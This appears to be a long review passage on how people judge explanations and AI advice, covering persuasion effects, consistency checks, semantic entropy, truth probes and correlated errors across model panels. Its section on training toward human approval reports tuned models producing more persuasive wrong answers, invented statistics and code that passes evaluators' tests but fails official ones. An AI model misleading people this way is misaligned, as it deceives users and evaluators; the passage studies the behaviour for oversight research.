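In 2008 Weisberg and colleagues tested written explanations of psychological findings. One finding, the "curse of knowledge", is that people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble taking the point of view of someone who doesn't know what they know. The bad one restated the finding and added only that people judge their own knowledge better than other people's. Some readers saw these explanations with an extra remark about brain scans and frontal lobe circuitry, which explained nothing. The 81 novices and 22 neuroscience students rated the bad explanations higher when they included the neuroscience. The 48 experts did not, and they rated good explanations lower when they included it.

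In *Replicating the ‘seductive allure of neuroscience explanations’ effect in a classroom experiment*, Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues (2024) repeated the study online with 430 people, whose education ranged from no high-school diploma to professorships in neuroscience. They too found that irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among less expert readers. A meta-analysis they cite, of 60 experiments with about 13,800 participants, found a small but reliable effect on laypeople.

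The effect does not always appear. Väth's team also gave the curse-of-knowledge explanations to 887 biology and biochemistry students between 2008 and 2022. Among them, the irrelevant neuroscience lowered the average rating of the good explanation from 0.83 to 0.28, on a scale from −2 to 2, and barely changed the rating of the bad one.

A related finding, that people agree more with an article when a brain image accompanies it, has not held up. Michael and colleagues (2013) combined the original study's data with ten new experiments using the same materials and concluded that the image has little or no influence. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* lists several experiments in which neuroscience text produced the effect without images. The effect also extends beyond neuroscience. Väth and colleagues cite a study in which readers of explanations from several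 sciences preferred those that included irrelevant information from a more fundamental science.

Readers also gave surprisingly little credit for a real explanation. In the online study, good explanations averaged 0.89 on a scale from −3 to 3, and restatements averaged 0.20. In the team's statistical model, the odds of reaching any given rating were about twice as high for a good explanation as for a restatement. So whatever rating counts as a pass, a pass at most about doubles the odds that an explanation is good rather than a restatement. An explanation's topic affected its ratings about as much as its quality did.

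It is less clear that expertise helps readers tell explanations from restatements. The online study included 84 people with a doctorate or an academic post in neuroscience or a related field. They resisted the irrelevant neuroscience, but Väth and colleagues found no evidence that they were better than other readers at recognizing restatements, and some of them gave restatements two or three points. An earlier study by Hopkins and colleagues was more encouraging, with experts giving good explanations an average of 1.53 and bad ones −0.66, although individual ratings varied widely.

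In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to judge the quality of two pieces of research from their published abstracts, one about food sharing among foragers and the other about former prisoners looking for work. For each person, one of the two abstracts ended with an extra sentence about a mathematical model of "sequential effects", including an equation adapted from an unrelated paper. Nothing in either abstract corresponded to the equation's symbols.

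| Field of degree | People | Change in rating with the equation (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The results for the first two groups are statistically indistinguishable from zero. The overall effect is modest, about a fifth of the standard deviation between people, and comes from one experiment with two abstracts. Experience of reading research did not weaken the effect, which was at least as strong among people who had read more than 100 research reports as among those who had read between 10 and 100.

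Together with Weisberg's results, this suggests that training in the subject that supplies the decoration protects readers much more than general education does. Eriksson did not test this explanation directly, and people who choose technical degrees may differ in other ways. If it is right, people who take advice from AI systems may often lack this protection, because the systems can use terms and equations from any field and few readers have training in all of them.

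### Sentences with no meaning

*On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) reports experiments with sentences that, unlike neuroscience terms or equations, have no meaning in any context. The sentences, such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", came from websites that randomly assemble buzzwords into grammatical sentences. In the first study, 279 undergraduates rated ten of them from 1 ("not at all profound") to 5 ("very profound"). The average was 2.6. About 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3 ("fairly profound"), and only 18% gave an average below 2.

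The scale probably flatters the sentences. Four of its five options credit a sentence with some profundity, and the instructions asked readers to think about what each one might mean. Comparisons between different kinds of text are therefore more informative than the raw scores. A later study with 114 people mixed the random sentences with vague tweets by the author Deepak Chopra, and added ordinary statements and motivational quotations:

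| Kind of text | Example | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | "Newborn babies require constant attention" | 1.44 |
| Random sentences and vague tweets | "Imagination is inside exponential space time events" | 2.72 |
| Motivational quotations | "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 3.05 |

Readers easily told grand statements from plain ones, but they rated the meaningful grand statements only slightly above the empty ones. In another study, participants rated Chopra's tweets as a little more profound than the random sentences (2.77 against 2.46), and those who gave one kind higher ratings tended strongly to do the same for the other (a correlation of 0.88). The researchers had chosen especially vague tweets, so the result may not hold for all of Chopra's writing.

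People who did well on reasoning problems gave lower ratings to the empty sentences but not to the motivational quotations, so they were not simply harder to impress. But reasoning skill helped only a little. Its correlation with the gap between a reader's ratings of the two was 0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in that gap.

AI advice is seldom as empty as a random string of buzzwords, so these results matter most for the occasional passage that a reader admires without being able to say what it claims. Sperber's guru effect would make such a passage seem even deeper to a reader who trusts the AI. Pennycook's experiments did not include this effect, because the readers did not know who had written the sentences.

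### Explanations written by language models

Researchers can measure how well readers tell right AI answers from wrong ones by using questions with known answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, did this with 301 people. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. The questions were either general trivia or multiple-choice problems ranging from high school to professional exam level, and most participants had no expertise in the subjects. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose a mix of easy and hard questions, and the models got between 50% and 63% of them right.

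Their main measure is how often a reader was more confident in a randomly chosen correct answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50% and perfect judgement 100%. With the models' ordinary explanations, readers scored only 59% to 60%. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 75% to 78%. The models' internal states therefore contained useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers.

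In a second experiment, the models wrote explanations of different lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure", without reasons. Readers were least confident in answers without reasons and most confident in those with long explanations. But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 54% with long explanations and 57% with no reasons.

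*People’s explanatory preferences for scientific phenomena* cites earlier evidence that people prefer longer explanations, explanations with more causes, and explanations that attach an empty label to what they are meant to explain.

Stated confidence also had a strong effect. The researchers told the models to sound sure, somewhat sure or unsure, regardless of how likely the answer was to be right, and readers were more confident in an answer when the model sounded surer. The models could give reasons to match any tone. In answer to a physics question, GPT-3.5 correctly said that two carts that collide and stick together end up with the same velocity. When told to sound unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together.

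All three models are old, and current ones would get far more of these questions right. A reader who trusted every answer would then be right more often, but only because more of the answers were correct. The remaining errors would not necessarily be easier to spot, since written reasoning can stay coherent when accuracy falls, as it did in Akimitsu's tests.

### Training on human approval

An experiment by Wen and colleagues is the best-known evidence that tuning a model towards human approval makes its wrong answers harder to recognise. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, judged answers about stories, and ten computing and engineering students judged programs.

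Before tuning, the model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to spot. They might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other, or cite irrelevant evidence. After tuning, these arguments were consistent, with subtler fallacies and more believable invented evidence. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because of statistics the model had made up. The programs also became harder to read, so evaluators relied on running a few tests of their own. In one case, the tuned model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the benchmark's official tests, compared with 58% for the untuned model's program.

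The evaluators seemed to try at least as hard after tuning as before. They used the full three minutes on the story questions both times, and spent slightly longer on the tuned model's programs. Even so, in one setup they chose wrongly between two possible answers 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing.

However, the models' training had serious faults. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that it cut stories averaging about 5,000 tokens (word fragments) down to the first 480 or so. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. The automatic judge that stood in for human approval during training received none of the story. So the model could seldom work out the right answer, and the judge could not reward it for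 doing so. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model learned to choose the same letter about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

They then gave the full story to both the model and the judge, switched to a newer model and let it reason before answering. With these changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original setup accuracy had stayed near 50% while the judge's scores rose. In one control run, they put the faults back and kept the newer model. Accuracy stayed low, but the model no longer gained approval at the expense of accuracy, so the missing text alone does not explain the original result.

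The re-examination also has gaps. Chandna and colleagues retrained only one of the three setups and did not repeat the human evaluations. For the programming task, they found that the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not test what difference this made.

Wen's figures still show how often hurried readers accepted wrong answers from those models, but they are no longer good evidence of how much ordinary training on human approval raises that rate. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding approval gives a model an incentive to mislead, and Zhou's experiment with a machine judge showed the same tendency without these faults.

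The faulty setup also closely resembles the problem of unverifiable advice. The model usually could not know the answer and the judge could not check it, so the judge could reward only a plausible argument. The model became more persuasive but no more accurate. When the model could find the answer and the judge could see the evidence, accuracy improved. Approval is therefore likely to be least reliable on the questions where people most need help.

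### What an impression of depth is worth

The results from Steyvers and colleagues give a rough likelihood ratio for a lay reader's impression. Suppose readers' confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, and an answer counts as convincing if readers' confidence in it is above the midpoint between the two peaks. A score of about 60% on their measure then means readers find about 57% of right answers and 43% of wrong ones convincing, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.3.

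| Chance that the claim is genuine before reading | Chance after a reader finds it convincing |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 57% |
| 95% | 96% |

In the last row, nearly all of the reader's justified confidence comes from the adviser's record rather than from reading the explanation. These figures also concern established facts, about which a reader may remember something relevant. Readers have less to compare with a claim that goes beyond what anyone knows, so there is little reason to expect their impressions of such a claim to be more reliable.

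A clear explanation from a person can be much better evidence than this, because people usually have to understand a subject to explain it well, and a listener can often check whether they do by asking an unexpected question. The experiments show traces of this connection. Students could tell full lectures from thin ones when the delivery was flat, and the untuned model's wrong answers often contradicted themselves.

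Signs of understanding become unreliable when someone can produce them without understanding the subject. Dr. Fox needed an invented biography, a prepared script and a contrived discussion to do this for an hour. It takes almost no effort to get a language model to do the same on any subject, even in response to unexpected questions. Training a model to give persuasive answers can also remove the visible slips that used to accompany mistakes.

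An argument that contradicts itself is at least partly wrong, no matter who wrote it, but a clumsily written one may still be correct. A reader who judged Liam Price's ChatGPT proof by its style would have wrongly rejected it.

Wording can also be useful when it varies with how likely an answer is to be correct. Steyvers and colleagues found that readers became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when a model's stated confidence matched its internal probability. But "I am sure" looks the same whether or not a developer has made the two match, so readers need evidence from outside the text to know how far to trust the phrase.

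## Experiments on consistency: asking the same thing in different ways

A reader who cannot judge whether an answer is right can often see that two answers contradict each other. Suppose a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the football World Cup and a 40% chance of getting past the group stage. A team can't win the tournament without getting past the group stage, so even a reader with no forecasting skill can tell, before the tournament starts, that at least one forecast is wrong.

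Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, use a similar example and state the general rule like this:

P(x₁, x₂, …) ⇒ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …)

Here f is the system under test, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the questions. P is a known relation between the questions, and Q is a relation that the true answers must have whenever P holds. In the World Cup example, P is that the first event cannot happen without the second, and Q is that the second probability is at least as high as the first. A person must be able to check P and Q but doesn't need to know any of the true answers. A single violation proves that at least one answer is wrong, though not which one. Passing proves much less, since a forecaster who gave a hopeless team a 90% chance of winning and a 95% chance of surviving the group stage would pass.

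### A superhuman chess engine

Fluri's team first tried the method on Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine that plays far better than any human. No human can say with authority whether Leela's evaluation of a difficult position is right, but the rules of chess make some positions equivalent, and a beginner can see which. Leela scores each position from −1 (a certain loss) through 0 (a draw) to 1 (a certain win). The researchers tested four rules:

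- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Recommended moves.** Playing the move Leela considers best should hardly change the evaluation, which already assumes best play.
- **Position mirroring.** Giving White Black's set-up and Black White's leaves the same game with the colours exchanged.
- **Board transformations.** Rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference if there are no pawns and neither side can castle, because nothing else in chess depends on direction.

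For each of the first three rules, they used 400,000 positions from a database of games. For the last rule, they generated 200,000 positions without pawns, compared each with seven rotated or reflected versions, and recorded the largest difference.

| Rule | Differ by more than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 | More than 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
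| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but a few were extreme. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a move, then estimated the chance at 0% once Black had played it. The move was a blunder that gave White an opportunity to checkmate.

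Giving Leela eight times as much search per position reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. The researchers also replaced random sampling with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions and keeps those with the largest contradictions. Against a stronger setting of Leela, the algorithm found differences above 0.75 in 0.09% of positions, compared with 0.01% for random sampling. It found fewer small differences than random sampling did, so its advantage was in finding the worst errors. Someone who tests an adviser with a few arbitrary questions could easily miss its worst advice.

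Leela still beats every human player, so a violation shows that one evaluation is wrong but not that the engine's advice is generally poor. A player who stopped using Leela after one contradiction would lose a lot of good advice.

### Forecasts that contradict each other

The same researchers asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of early 2023, 380 questions about the future in 1,220 versions. The probabilities of an event and its opposite should add up to 100%. GPT-3.5-turbo missed by more than 20 percentage points on 53% of these pairs, and GPT-4 on 11%. GPT-4 also gave clearly different answers to rewordings of the same question 12.5% of the time. Randomness in the models' replies explained less than a fifth of the large differences between rewordings. The hardest rule links the probabilities of two events with the probability of each given the other. GPT-4 did little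 better on it than GPT-3.5-turbo, with large violations in 59% of cases compared with 69%.

In another test, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail. For 78 of 1,560 suspects, it denied bail based on the original criminal record but granted bail when the researchers made the record worse.

These models are long out of date, but the question of whether consistency predicts accuracy is still relevant. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They measured inconsistency by the profit a gambler could make from it. If a bookmaker prices a ticket that pays a dollar at 60 cents for both "it will rain" and "it will not rain", a gambler can sell the bookmaker one of each, collect $1.20 and pay out exactly one dollar, making 20 cents whether or not it rains.

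Their measure uses a type of market in which prices move as people trade, so the amounts differ from those in the ticket example. If a forecaster gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the guaranteed profit is

V = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

Consistent forecasts of 50% and 50% give V = 0. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, which the researchers used as the threshold for a violation. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also add up to ten points away from 100%, but they give about 0.06, because an error of a given size matters more when one forecast is close to 0% or 100%.

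The team applied ten such rules to models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, using questions that had been settled since the models' training data ended. They compared how much each model broke the rules with its Brier score, the average squared gap between its probabilities and what happened. A correlation of 1 would mean that more inconsistency always went with less accuracy, and 0 would mean no relation.

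| Rule | Questions from forecasting sites | Questions from news articles |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional probability | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Rewording | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Event and its opposite | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten rules combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |
| For comparison: errors on a general knowledge test | 0.55 | 0.38 |

On this measure, all ten rules together predicted forecasting accuracy only slightly better than an ordinary exam did. A second measure of inconsistency predicted it better, with combined correlations of 0.85 and 0.66. The conditional rule did best on the gambler's measure. Under this rule, the chance of rain multiplied by the chance of a cancelled match if it rains must equal the chance of both.

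A forecaster who knows nothing and answers 50% to every question passes the rewording test and the opposites test perfectly. But this forecaster fails the conditional rule, because 50% of 50% is 25%, not 50%. Paleka and colleagues suspect that it is hard to satisfy many different rules at once without a coherent picture of the world.

The correlations come from comparing a limited selection of whole systems. They support using consistency to choose between forecasters when the outcomes are years away, but not to estimate how likely any single forecast is to be right.

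### Asking the same question ten times

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a person can also repeat a question without changing it. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure how much the meaning of the answers varies:

1. Ask the model the same question ten times.
2. Sort the answers into groups with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" go together. Two answers belong together if each implies the other.
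3. Work out p, the share of answers in each group.
4. Calculate −Σ p log p, which means multiplying each share by its natural logarithm, adding up the results and reversing the sign.

If all ten answers fall into one group, p is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the semantic entropy is 0. If the groups contain five, three and two answers, the three terms are about 0.35, 0.36 and 0.32, and the total is about 1.03. Ten answers with ten different meanings give the maximum, about 2.30. This simplified version uses counts. The standard version also uses the model's probabilities, but the two performed about equally well.

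When the researchers asked Meta's LLaMA 2 what a protein called stard10 does, one reply described the cell's internal skeleton, another the exchange of genetic material, and a third the breakdown of fats. Each was fluent, and a reader who saw only one would have had no warning that it might be wrong. The researchers use "confabulation" only for wrong answers like these that change with irrelevant details. The step that sorts answers into groups can also go wrong. When asked when a television service began, the model sometimes gave the full date and sometimes only the year. The method put the two forms in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as unreliable.

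Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer as less certain than a right one 79% of the time. A simpler measure that ignored meaning did so 69% of the time. Lay readers who judged answers by their explanations scored about 60% in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, though with different models and questions. The same rough conversion that gave those readers a likelihood ratio of 1.3 gives semantic entropy about 2.5. This is an improvement and requires no knowledge of the subject, but it would raise a 1% chance that a claim is genuine to only about 2.5%.

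### Current models on elementary questions

The newest models still answer inconsistently on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 of them on 544 prompts, with tasks such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture without steam rising from them. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the prompts form 136 families of four related items. A model passes a family only if it answers all four items correctly on each of four attempts, for a total of 16 correct answers.

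The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try but passed only 86% of families on average. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, answering 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single try and passing 92.4% of families (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). If its errors had been random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about 70% of the time. Its errors were therefore clustered in a few families, and someone who asked about anything else would have seen almost no inconsistency.

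Kelly and colleagues selected the original questions partly because at least one of five slightly older models had got them wrong, so the results overstate how often models fail on everyday questions. Faisal reports that the human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt. Visual errors accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text.

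All five leading models solved every family at least once, so their failures were lapses in things they could do, which repeating the question exposes well. However, the exam uses an answer key to measure repeated correctness. A model that gave the same wrong answer 16 times would score zero, but it would look perfectly consistent to someone without the key.

### Errors that stay the same

A stable false belief passes every consistency test. Someone certain that the Earth is flat will say so however the question is phrased, and will deny that it is round. Someone with a coherent ideology can give matching answers to hundreds of related questions. A model that has memorised a common mistake from its training data will repeat it as consistently as a fact. Pseudo-profound text also passes, because it can't contradict anything.

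*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) studied cases in which a model gives the same wrong answer every time. In its tests, semantic entropy scored 88% on wrong answers that varied and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, on wrong answers that stayed the same. The low score is almost inevitable, because answers that all mean the same thing have almost no entropy. These consistent errors were at least as common in larger models as in smaller ones. Using a second model helped detect them, though different models can share mistakes.

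When a model reasons before answering, its remaining errors seem to become more uniform. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two sizes of Qwen3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, with reasoning switched on and off. For both sizes, on all five sets of questions, two wrong answers to the same question matched more often with reasoning on. For the larger model on one set of mathematics problems, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%.

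Reasoning also made the models wrong less often. The share of problems they got right in fewer than half of eight attempts fell from 37% to 14%. A user is therefore better off with reasoning switched on, but repeating the question will reveal a smaller proportion of the remaining errors.

Althoubi also cites results from Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on difficult science questions when more than 80% of its 50 answers to a question agreed. The figure is uncertain because it comes from students' separate runs, with no record of the exact model version. Some of the agreement in Ding's data came from the order of the multiple-choice options, and when the order changed, the accuracy of the most common answer fell from 50% to 29%. Shuffling the options would have exposed this problem, which simply repeating the questions did not.

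In medicine, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) similarly reports that models which applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to mistakes that clinicians had confirmed, even after allowing for their scores on ordinary benchmarks. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) concludes that current methods for detecting false output detect consistency rather than correctness.

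### Consistency as a training target

A developer who finds contradictions in a model's answers might train the model to avoid them. If the training corrects how the model represents the world, its answers should also become more accurate. But the model can become consistent more easily, for example by converting every version of a question into one standard form and answering only that, which makes its answers match whether or not they are true.

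The experiments give little reason to expect that making a model more consistent will automatically make it more accurate. Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. Large violations of the opposites rule fell from 11% to 3%, but violations of the other rules did not fall. Paleka and colleagues mathematically adjusted a model's forecasts until they satisfied a chosen rule. This made the forecasts more consistent on that rule, but did not reliably make them more consistent on other rules or more accurate. Neither team retrained a model, so these results are only indirect evidence about what training would do.

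Researchers have also looked for consistency inside models, in the hope of finding what a model represents as true even when its output says something else. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed training a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity, without giving it any correct answers. The probe sees each question twice, once followed by "yes" and once by "no", and gives the two versions scores p₊ and p₋ between 0 and 1. Training minimises

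[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + [min(p₊, p₋)]²

The first term penalises scores that don't add up to 1. The second rules out the trivial solution of giving 0.5 to both. The hope was that few features of a model's activity other than truth would satisfy both conditions.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that any yes-or-no feature of the questions can reduce both terms to zero. For example, a probe could respond only to whether a question has an even number of letters, giving p₊ = 1 and p₋ = 0 if the number is even and p₊ = 0 and p₋ = 1 if it is odd. Both terms would then be zero for every question, even though the probe's output doesn't depend on which answer is true.

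The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training will find them, so the team also tested which probes training produces. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of prompts containing film reviews, which the probes were supposed to classify as positive or negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than chance, and many probes had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" instead. When the prompt included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes learned what Alice thought.

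Later work found the same weakness in other methods. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used a range of them to label political statements as true or false. Nearly all produced labels that followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy. Some also gave confident verdicts on political value judgements, which have no correct answer. The models were fairly small, but one danger Canavan and colleagues identify doesn't depend on size: people would use these methods where they have no correct answers to compare with, so a failure could go unnoticed.

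*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) responds to the concern that consistency training could settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. It argues that a model starts with so much knowledge from its training data that most false systems of belief conflict with some of it. This is plausible for questions on which the training data is mostly right. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports a test without that support, using pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no way to learn of this preference, and the paper's consistency-based method did no better than guessing. A new discovery may be closer to the poems than to established facts, because the training data may not cover it or may contain the mistake it corrects.

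### Why a contradiction counts for more than agreement

Failing a well-designed consistency check is strong evidence that a claim is wrong, but passing one is only weak evidence that it is right. Suppose that 95% of genuine claims and 60% of empty ones pass a check made up of related questions. An empty claim is then eight times as likely as a genuine one to fail, but a genuine claim is only about 1.6 times as likely as an empty one to pass. If a claim has a 50% chance of being genuine before the check, failing lowers that chance to 11% and passing raises it to 61%. If training the AI for consistency increases the pass rate of empty claims to 90%, passing raises the chance only to 51%.

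Genuine claims sometimes fail a consistency check because the other answer is wrong or because the questions weren't equivalent. Two phrasings that look equivalent may differ in a date or a definition. Paleka's team used a language model to write many of the related questions and another model call to reject bad ones, so some of the violations they counted may have been caused by faulty questions. A person who finds a contradiction should first check that the two answers cannot both be true.

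How someone asks also affects how much a pass shows. Both teams put each question to the model separately, which is a fairer test because the model can match its earlier answer within a single conversation. Questions about consequences are likely to reveal more than rewordings, as the conditional rule did for forecasters. An investor who hears that a company's sales will double could ask, in separate conversations, how many staff it will need, how much stock it will have to buy and what share of the market it will hold, and see whether the figures can all be true.

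## Experiments on agreement between models

Asking one model the same question many times cannot expose a mistake that it makes every time. A different model may not make that mistake, so agreement between several models should be better evidence than one model's agreement with itself. This advantage shrinks the more often the models make the same mistakes.

### The jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet described the best case in 1785. A group votes on a question with two possible answers, and each member has the same probability p of being right, independently of the others. If p is above one half, adding members makes the majority more likely to be right, and in a large enough group it is almost certain to be. Adding members has the opposite effect if p is below one half.

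If three voters are each right with probability p, the probability that all three or exactly two are right, making the majority correct, is p³ + 3p²(1 − p). Three advisers who are each right 70% of the time therefore have a correct majority 78% of the time. With 14 such advisers the figure is 94%, but *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) points out that anyone who has seen the votes should go by the margin. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that a majority with a lead of d votes is right are (p ÷ (1 − p))ᵈ to 1. After an 8–6 split, the majority has only an 84.5% chance of being right, the same as when two advisers agree and nobody else votes, because the lead is two in both cases. A 14–0 vote would put the odds above 100,000 to 1.

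Both of the theorem's conditions may fail when the advice is a new discovery. If a claim contradicts most of the training data, each model may be more likely to be wrong about it than right, and a larger panel will then be more likely to reject the truth. Researchers have measured the other condition, independence, in some detail.

### How many opinions a panel is worth

Suppose n advisers each estimate some quantity, their errors all have the same variance σ², and any two of them have errors with correlation ρ. The average of their estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n. An average of m independent estimates would have variance σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent opinions:

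m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. For seven models with an error correlation of 0.6, the formula gives 7 ÷ 4.6, or about 1.5. As n grows, the result approaches 1 ÷ ρ, so adding more models cannot raise it above about 1.7.

For two models that each accept or reject a claim, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the share of false claims that both accept. If the models separately accept shares p₁ and p₂ of false claims, the joint share is

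p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁))√(p₂(1 − p₂))

The first part is the share of false claims that independent models would both accept by chance, and the second is the extra share due to correlated errors. The table below assumes that one model accepts 10% of false claims, the other accepts 5%, and both accept every genuine claim.

| Relation between the two models' errors | False claims that both accept | Likelihood ratio when both accept | Chance that the claim is genuine, starting from 1% |
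|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5% | 200 | 67% |
| Correlation of 0.3 | 2.5% | 41 | 29% |
| Complete overlap | 5% | 20 | 17% |

In the last row, the weaker model accepts everything that the better one does, so consulting it adds nothing.

### Measurements of shared error

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models' stored answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it measured how often both chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company shared more errors, as did accurate models from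 different companies.

Similar training may not explain all of this agreement, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. Whatever the cause, nobody can tell a shared mistake from a correct answer by counting votes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Accurate models agree often simply because they are often right: two independent models with 90% accuracy give the same correct answer to 81% of questions. The team's measure therefore counts only agreement beyond chance:

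(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers counted two different wrong answers as a disagreement. They sorted 130 models into five groups by ability and compared each model with others in its group that came from different developers. Mistakes overlapped more among the more capable models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much shared errors weaken a majority vote among models. Nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items, the majority answer from 100 people counted as correct. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single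 model. Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent. Unanimity was still some evidence that the majority was right, since about 290 of the 720 correct majorities were unanimous, compared with 29 of the 280 wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.9. Some items were ambiguous, so a model that disagreed with most people was not always mistaken. But even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges.

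In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave fifteen models 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5% of the time. Models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the votes did not show which one. A user without an answer key also would not have known that Gemini was the most accurate.

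*Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026) reports a similar pattern when models judged why pupils made mistakes in mathematics tutoring. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, three models scored 0.76 to 0.78 with one another but only 0.52 to 0.60 with the human consensus. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), the errors in trading calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were equivalent to about 1.03 independent ones.

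Correlations between pairs can also understate how often all the models in a panel are wrong together. Suppose three models each get half of all questions wrong, and the errors of any two are uncorrelated. All three might still be wrong together on a quarter of the questions, or on none. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Because the count is small, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

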